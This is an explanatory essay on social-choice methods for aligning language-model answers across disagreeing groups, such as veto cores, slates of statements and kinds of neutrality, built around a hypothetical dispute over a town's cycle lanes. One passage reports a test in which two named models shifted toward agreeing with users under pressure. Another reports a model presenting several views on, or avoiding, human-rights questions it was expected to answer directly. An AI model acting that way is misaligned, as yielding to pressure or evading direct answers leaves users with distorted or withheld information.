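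One way to apply the principle is to let people take turns striking out the statements they like least. With 100 people, each strikes out about 1% of the model's possible output, and a few statements survive. The ten disabled residents could strike out the tenth they like least, so they could block Compromise only if Compromise and For together made up less than 10% of the output. If the model tends to write versions of Compromise, as models with little variety in their answers might, the residents won't be able to strike them all out.

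Chooi and colleagues prove that a developer can find a statement close to the core by sampling a limited number of statements and people. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, statements chosen by the Schulze rule sometimes fell well outside the core. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually came close to it, but did much worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. Nobody has shown that real minorities would be satisfied with these statements.

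Stronger vetoes lower overall welfare, and *k-Approval Veto* (2025) finds that the loss is large under the full protection of the proportional veto core. The paper describes a family of rules in which an answer is harder to strike out if many voters rank it among their top k. The developer again has to choose a number, since a low k favors the majority and a high k protects minorities.

### Which answers are acceptable at all?

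In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask instead which of several answers a society should permit. Their version of the veto core uses approval as well as rankings, and nobody can help block an answer they approve of.

With this change, All Views is no longer blocked if each resident approves of exactly the answers that most of their group approves of. Supporters and opponents then approve of All Views, so they can't block it, even though they prefer Compromise. The disabled residents are still too few to block Compromise, so both answers are in the core. Dong and colleagues add the principle that if everyone approves of some answer, the rule should exclude any answer that someone disapproves of. All Views then wins, because it is the only answer that all three groups approve of. With the town's actual approval rates, no answer has everyone's approval,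 so this principle wouldn't apply.

The team tested several rules on 319 sets of four AI-written responses to ethical questions. People had ranked the responses in each set and could mark any as unacceptable. A simple majority rule permits any response that at least half of the people accept. In 50 sets, it permitted a response that a cohesive minority should have been able to block. The approval-based veto core never did this, but in 52 sets it permitted a response that fewer than half of the people accepted.

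The 50 cases show that majority approval can override substantial minorities on real AI answers, but none of them involves a very small minority. With four responses, at most 75% of the options can rank above the one in question, so a coalition needs more than a quarter of the people to block it. A group the size of the disabled residents could have objected in all 319 sets without affecting the count.

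Dong and colleagues recommend a compromise, the *approval-weighted veto core*, that avoids both kinds of failure. A coalition's power to rule out options depends on its size relative to the number of people who approve of the answer. In a town of 100 where everyone outside the coalition approves, a coalition of 35 can rule out 35/65, or 54%, of the options, and a coalition of ten can rule out 10/90, or 11%. The rule therefore greatly strengthens large minorities but barely helps small ones.

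### Slates of statements

A developer could also write several statements instead of one. In *generative social choice*, a language model helps produce a short list, or slate, on which each statement represents a similar number of people. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) defines when a slate is fair. With n people and k statements, the method assigns each statement to about n/k people. The slate is unfair if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

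With ten statements for the town's 100 people, the disabled residents could insist on one that suits them as well as Access does. Unlike cross-group approval, the rule gives nobody else a say over that statement, so supporters' dislike of Access wouldn't count against it. With only three statements, a group needs 34 people to make such a demand, so a fair slate might leave the disabled residents out.

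*Generative Social Choice* (2025) extends the method to statements of different lengths. It argues that the space given to each opinion should be proportional to the number of people who hold it, because giving a common and a rare opinion equal space might make readers think the two were equally popular. In a 150-word answer, the disabled residents would then get about 15 words, which is enough to state their claim but hardly enough to explain it.

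Giving each group's view space in proportion to the group's size works well in a report on what residents think. It works less well in an answer about the plan's effects, where the length of an explanation should depend on how much the reader needs to know. Coverage targets avoid this problem because they count each viewpoint once, however few people hold it. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate of statements also doesn't produce common ground, since each group can get its own statement without accepting any other group's.

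### Which minority objections deserve protection?

Each remedy gives small groups more influence, whether or not their objections deserve it. A score based only on votes treats the ten disabled residents much like the three people who accept only Against.

A group's size doesn't determine whether its view is legitimate or whether it should have a veto. A better test is what its members would lose. If Compromise goes ahead, the disabled residents lose access to their homes for a year, while most opponents have to park further away. As with any conflict of interests, a developer can check this by changing the stakes. For example, the developer could revise the plan to include parking bays at the disabled residents' doors and see whether their approval of Compromise rises.

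The developer should also ask what people are objecting to. The disabled residents reject Compromise because of what it would do to them. Someone who rejects All Views because it includes the cyclists' case is objecting to other people being heard, as some PARETO participants seemed to do on abortion. If that objection were enough to block All Views, one minority could silence another. Votes don't distinguish between these two kinds of objection, so raters have to explain their choices, as many did for Community Alignment.

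An objection also deserves more weight when it is shared and stable. Dong and colleagues distinguish a cohesive minority that ranks an answer near the bottom from scattered people who barely disapprove of it and agree on little else. Repeat ratings would help exclude objections that disappear the next day. If a small group has too few ratings to show that its objection is shared and stable, the developer should collect more before dismissing it.

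People will still disagree about some of these judgments. Dong and colleagues require that people be able to identify the coalition responsible whenever a rule excludes an answer. A developer could do the same by publishing which groups the score counts, which group blocked each rejected answer, and what reasons its members gave. Disabled residents could then see that they were missing from the list and ask to be added.

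## When is agreement the wrong goal?

Suppose the town's developer has counted every group, including the disabled residents, and trained a model to write only answers that all of them approve of. Some critics would still object, because they doubt that developers should seek agreement at all. Their objections concern facts, rights, open political conflict and whether people need to agree. We have to weigh each objection against what a town would lose by giving up on agreement.

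### Why share a source with your opponents?

Supporters and opponents of the cycle lanes will still share a street and a council after the decision, and may well use the same model. Stray and colleagues base their case for equal approval on mediation, where a neutral mediator keeps the trust of both sides. If each camp relied on its own model, the two might no longer share enough information to settle other disputes. Stray and colleagues accept that some models should promote a cause, but argue that the public also needs some models that people on every side trust.

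In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described how people with incompatible beliefs can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state should not judge religion. Rawls was writing about the basic rules of a society, so his argument is a better case for seeking agreement on a model's general rules than on each of its answers.

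Stray and colleagues draw on an earlier idea of Rawls's, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society. Someone who doesn't know which side of a dispute she will be on has reason to want a rule that treats the sides alike, but the thought experiment doesn't determine which rule that is. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recount how the economist John Harsanyi used a similar argument for giving everyone equal weight, since someone behind the veil is equally likely to be anyone. In the town, a person who reasoned this way would pick Compromise, which has the highest average approval. If she cared most about the worst position she might hold, she would pick All Views, because few disabled residents approve of Compromise.

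Stray and colleagues also appeal to Habermas's ideal that citizens should take part in politics as equals. But equal approval gives each side equal weight regardless of its size, and it is a pooled average that weights each person equally. Rating a finished answer is also a more limited way to participate than helping to write it.

Ovadya's case for bridging depends less on ideals of fairness. He argues that no way of ranking posts is neutral, since even a feed that shows the newest posts first rewards the people who post most often. If every system rewards something, he would rather reward people who bridge divides, partly because he fears a "division threshold" beyond which a democracy can no longer function. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems divide people. But his point about neutrality also applies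 to language models, because any training target favors some answers over others. He also says the affected public should decide democratically what a system rewards, with bridging as the default.

### A true answer can be unpopular

People can approve of a false claim. Suppose again that shop sales hold steady during a trial of the lanes, but most opponents believe sales collapsed. A resident asks the model what happened. The table gives invented approval rates for three possible answers, leaving out the disabled residents for simplicity.

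| Answer | Supporters (55 people) | Opponents (35 people) | Average over all 90 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales held steady (true) | 90% | 30% | 67% | 0.30 |
| The evidence is mixed (false) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Sales collapsed (false) | 10% | 85% | 39% | 0.10 |

The false claim that the evidence is mixed scores highest on cross-group approval and is also the answer of maximum equal approval. If the starting model writes all three answers equally often, τ is 0.1, and the reward is the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the optimal trained model writes this claim about 20 times as often as the truth. The true answer has the highest pooled average, but only because the group that welcomes it is larger. With 35 supporters and 55 opponents, the claim that the evidence is mixed would have the highest pooled average, at 60% approval to the truth's 53%.

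Stray and colleagues reply that people object to misleading claims, which should push the model towards accuracy. If supporters knew the sales figures, only 20% of them might approve of the claim that the evidence is mixed, and the true answer would then have the highest minimum approval. This works only if enough people recognize the error, and there is some evidence that they can. Ovadya cites Allen and colleagues' finding that ratings from enough Birdwatch users came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. Stray and colleagues cite work by Martel and colleagues (2025), who found that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking. But those volunteers had set out to check claims, while someone who asks a chatbot about shop sales may have no other source. PARETO didn't test factual questions, so Stray and colleagues leave testing their prediction to future research.

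Approval can still help in choosing how to present the facts. An answer that gives the sales figures, explains where they came from and acknowledges the few shops that lost trade might win over many opponents who would reject a one-line correction.

PARETO avoids the problem by asking about values, for example whether people favor carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. But most answers about carbon taxes also contain claims about the climate. Stray and colleagues themselves say that facts and values are deeply entangled, because people disagree about which sources to trust, and learning what a policy does can change what they want. A developer who uses cross-group approval only for value questions therefore still has to check the facts in each answer. The safest order is to discard answers with false claims, however popular, and then use approval to choose among the rest.

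Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that facts and opinions are so easy to separate. They argue that communities have different standards for good evidence, and that these standards depend on culture as much as any other norm does. Communities do trust different kinds of evidence, but that doesn't make their conclusions equally accurate. The shops took in a certain amount of money during the trial, whatever anyone accepts as proof. Leibo and colleagues also rely on research findings themselves, and they accept that better information could resolve some disagreements.

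### Rights that don't depend on approval

Suppose the law guarantees disabled residents a parking space at their doors, and one of them asks whether the council may remove hers. The right answer is no, even if most of her neighbors resent it. Clyde (2022) raises this kind of objection in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, a reply to an early version of Ovadya's proposal. He argues that basic rights are difficult or impossible to express as something to optimize, because they hold regardless of the consequences. If approval is averaged, enough of it from other people can outweigh a right. The minimum formula prevents that, but it gives every group a veto, including any group that wants to deny the right.

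Models don't always answer questions about rights directly. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that they judged a model should answer directly, without balancing several views. GPT-4o answered 31 of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 33 and avoided another eight. Both models date from 2024, so these figures may not describe current models. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and in a small check, humans agreed with only 75% of its labels.

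Presenting several views on a right is sometimes appropriate. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits slavery, but it also promises paid holidays. A model asked whether slavery is acceptable doesn't need to present the case in favor, but there are several reasonable answers to how much paid holiday people should get.

Defenders of agreement can reply that someone has to decide which rights people have, and that broad agreement is one of the better ways to decide. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. But a right is useful largely because people can still rely on it when it becomes unpopular. A community can therefore agree on a list of rights through a demanding process and then protect the list from everyday changes in opinion. A developer could set and protect a model's rules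 in the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a different kind of protection, using an example in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A count of preferences would favor building it, but the developer could give copyright holders a veto. They connect this to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people should live by principles nobody could *reasonably* reject. The minimum formula lowers the score when any group disapproves, whatever the reason, whereas Scanlon's test counts an objection only if there is a good reason for it. Annoyance at hearing about a neighbor's legal rights probably isn't a good reason. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too.

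Treating two sides equally can also help the stronger one. Stray and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's criticism that formal equality between people in unequal positions preserves the status quo. They reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, and that equal approval gives each member of a smaller side more weight. They also argue that openly favoring one side would drive the other away from the shared source, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

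These replies work for many disputes but not all. If a few landlords have far more power than hundreds of tenants, requiring equal approval from both groups would give the landlords extra weight. Stray and colleagues allow for unequal weights in some disputes and would exclude some positions entirely, such as incitement to imminent violence. A developer can't derive exceptions like these from approval ratings and has to justify them some other way.

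### Unpopular causes and open conflict

In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, and by 2021 Gallup found 94% approval. A language model trained on public approval in 1958 would have learned not to defend these marriages, since hardly anyone in any large group would have liked an answer that did, and a reward model based on majority preference would have had the same problem.

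Maximum equal approval could have helped, but only if someone had recognized the dispute. A developer who chose from the issues that divide the public most, as the PARETO team did, would have skipped this one because the public was nearly united. If the developer had included it, the 4% would have counted as much as everyone else together. A balanced answer might then have brought their case to people who had never heard it, although it would have given the case for the bans equal space.

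This example looks easy in hindsight. Many other views that 4% of people held in 1958 still seem wrong today, and nobody could have used approval rates to tell which ones would prevail. The example is therefore a reason to let people find and argue for unpopular views, but not to favor a view because it is unpopular.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus more fundamentally. She argues that democracy needs open conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views, and that every consensus excludes someone. Clyde similarly fears that optimizing for bridging could soften public debate or silence some views, and asks whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news to suit a wider audience. He adds that extreme positions are sometimes necessary to move society forward.

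Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers part of this objection because it aims to make conflict more constructive, not to end it. For example, a platform could help people see that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they had assumed, without changing anyone's values. This is a good defense of the aim, but Clyde also doubts that any metric can capture it. Approval is easier to measure than understanding, and a model can win approval by leaving the conflict out. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Bridging Systems* lists as an open question whether bridging could amplify mainstream views at the expense of minorities.

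Mouffe's work can also support the search for broad approval. Stray and colleagues cite her to argue that a faction excluded from democratic processes is likely to attack democracy, so they would include even a dangerous idea once enough people believe it to create a recognizable controversy. Critics reply that repeating such ideas spreads them. PARETO can't settle this because the team didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

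A model can also stop acknowledging a conflict during a single conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues (2026) argue that when values are in dispute, a model should state the limits of its perspective, point out the conflict instead of smoothing it over, and revise its answer for good reasons rather than under pressure. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o shifted strongly towards agreement but did poorly at revising for good reasons. In the town, a model might start with All Views and then drop the opponents' case as soon as an impatient supporter complained. A developer who collected approval ratings only for first answers wouldn't notice the change.

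### Living together without converging

Leibo and colleagues argue that much work on alignment depends on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information and were free of bias and coercion. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry. Mathematicians can replace that axiom and still get a consistent geometry, though of a different kind of surface. Similarly, they think researchers can study AI safety without assuming that people will converge.

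They do so because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. For example, some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would divide things according to need, effort or social rank. Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a "polychrome quilt" rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the institutions and customs that let them live together, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

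A rule can work without wide approval of its content. People often obey a judge's unwelcome ruling because they accept the court's authority. Leibo and colleagues also describe how the US federal government used coercion to enforce school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. These examples weaken the argument that a society needs approval across groups to remain stable, although a society that relied mainly on coercion would be a poor model.

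They recommend four principles for designing AI systems:

- **Contextual grounding:** the system has information about where it is working and for whom.
- **Community customization:** communities shape the rules of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions.

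One advantage is that a system could fit its setting. A comedy-writing assistant can take risks that would be inappropriate in technical support. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single system for every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest of them.

Cross-group approval doesn't depend on the Axiom of Rational Convergence, since two people can approve of the same answer while expecting to disagree forever. The argument is a stronger objection to proposals such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would align AI with what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Its main challenge to cross-group approval is to the assumption that everyone should get the same answer.

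Letting communities set their own rules also moves some disagreements down a level without resolving them. If each neighborhood in the town customized its own model, the disabled residents would still be a minority in every neighborhood, and the street would still run through several neighborhoods. Some moral disagreements also fade over time. Approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% to 94%, though the polls don't show how much of the change came from rational argument.

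*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, partly on safety grounds. It argues that nobody can define normal operating conditions for a model meant for every purpose, so nobody can properly measure the harm it does. For a narrower use, such as medicine, developers can identify suitable standards. The paper also argues that a lack of consensus is not a failure that needs correcting.

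Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share these doubts about universal values but still give agreement an important role. They would have the people affected by each system negotiate standards for its social role, then align the system with those standards. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general assistant would respect its user's choices and avoid harming others. Developers would treat ratings as evidence of how well an answer meets the standards, rather than treating approval as the goal.

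For a model that informs the town about the lanes, the standard might be to report every group's case accurately. An opponent could accept this standard and still dislike an answer that met it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Konya and colleagues' mental-health experiment fits this expectation, since support for its objectives was nearly unanimous, but it left conflicts between objectives unresolved.

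PARETO found that participants' judgments of fairness partly reflected whether they agreed with the answer, so the ratings should be interpreted with caution. Judgments of whether an answer meets a standard may have the same weakness. If no agreement on standards emerges, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards that people would probably have agreed to. This requires much less negotiation, but the developer could mistake its own preferences for everyone's.

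### Neutrality by degrees

A developer who gives up on agreement might try to make the model neutral instead. Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible, because a moderate position is still a position and staying silent tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Even the idea of neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve, since the training data and the people who rate answers introduce biases.

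Neutrality can also mean neutral procedures, neutral aims or neutral effects, a distinction that *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts from Rawls. Rawls thought neutral effects were unachievable because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which beliefs flourish. Maximum equal approval does not guarantee neutral effects either. A developer can give both sides' ratings the same weight and still produce an answer that changes more minds on one side than on the other.

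Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, and the table applies them to the town.

| Level | Technique | What it could mean in the town | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss the lanes | The resident gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model explains how traffic orders work but doesn't answer the question | The reply may be confusing or seem to endorse current policy |
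| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | The answer may be too long or give weak claims equal standing |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | A biased answer can influence people despite the label |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment, whatever their politics | The model ignores personal needs |
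| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each resident's own leaning | It may reinforce people's biases |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Residents may be influenced anyway |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Residents choose among models with different leanings | Conflicting answers may confuse people, and some models may spread falsehoods |

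These techniques can't all be used together, because uniform neutrality gives a supporter and an opponent the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones. A developer therefore has to choose a kind of neutrality as well as a degree. Fisher and colleagues suggest either following a fixed decision tree, which is easier to inspect but handles ambiguous questions badly, or letting diverse groups of people choose, which is more flexible but may let the majority dominate.

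Cross-group approval could reduce that majority bias. It also doesn't require finding a neutral midpoint between left and right, since people on both sides judge the answer themselves. But Fisher and colleagues' argument still applies, because giving opposing sides equal weight reflects a political value that some people reject.

### Shared rules and private requests

The case for agreement is strongest when people can't avoid a shared decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects anyone except its user, because each person can use a different one. Disagreement is more dangerous when one person's system seriously harms others.

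A model's default rules are a shared decision. When a resident asks about the lanes without requesting a particular point of view, the model follows a default that the developer has already chosen and that may apply to millions of other people. Developers still need a default even if, as Leibo and colleagues argue, people needn't converge. Broad approval is a good way to choose one, such as a rule that the model sets out each group's case unless the user asks for something else.

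The objections about facts and rights still limit what the default can be. A model that tells residents what happened to shop sales should not repeat a comforting falsehood, even if every group in the town prefers it. The objection about conflict supports a default that still lets users ask for the best case for an unpopular view.

Most of the case for seeking agreement doesn't apply to private requests. If an opponent of the bike lanes asks for help with a letter to the council, the model doesn't need to write one that cyclists would approve of, because they can send their own letters and the council will read both. The letter can be as one-sided as she likes, but the model shouldn't invent a collapse in sales. If she asks for a letter threatening a councillor, the request directly affects someone else, and a good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, would refuse to harm that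 person.

The developer has some control over which choices have to be the same for everyone. A model with one fixed style gives everyone the same length and tone, while a setting lets each person choose their own. Community customization gives groups, such as a school or a religious organization, the same kind of choice. No setting can do this for the street, because the council has to make one decision for everyone about what to build there.

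Private requests can also have public effects when there are enough of them. Ovadya objects to letting people choose their own ranking systems because this would do little to change what politicians and journalists gain from being divisive. Stray and colleagues fear that people who rely on different models will lose a common source of information. One resident who asks only for arguments against the lanes does no harm to that common source, but if nearly everyone in both camps requested only their own side's arguments for years, they might no longer understand what the other side wanted. Each answer might look reasonable by itself, so a researcher would have to track how well residents understood each other's views over time to detect this effect.
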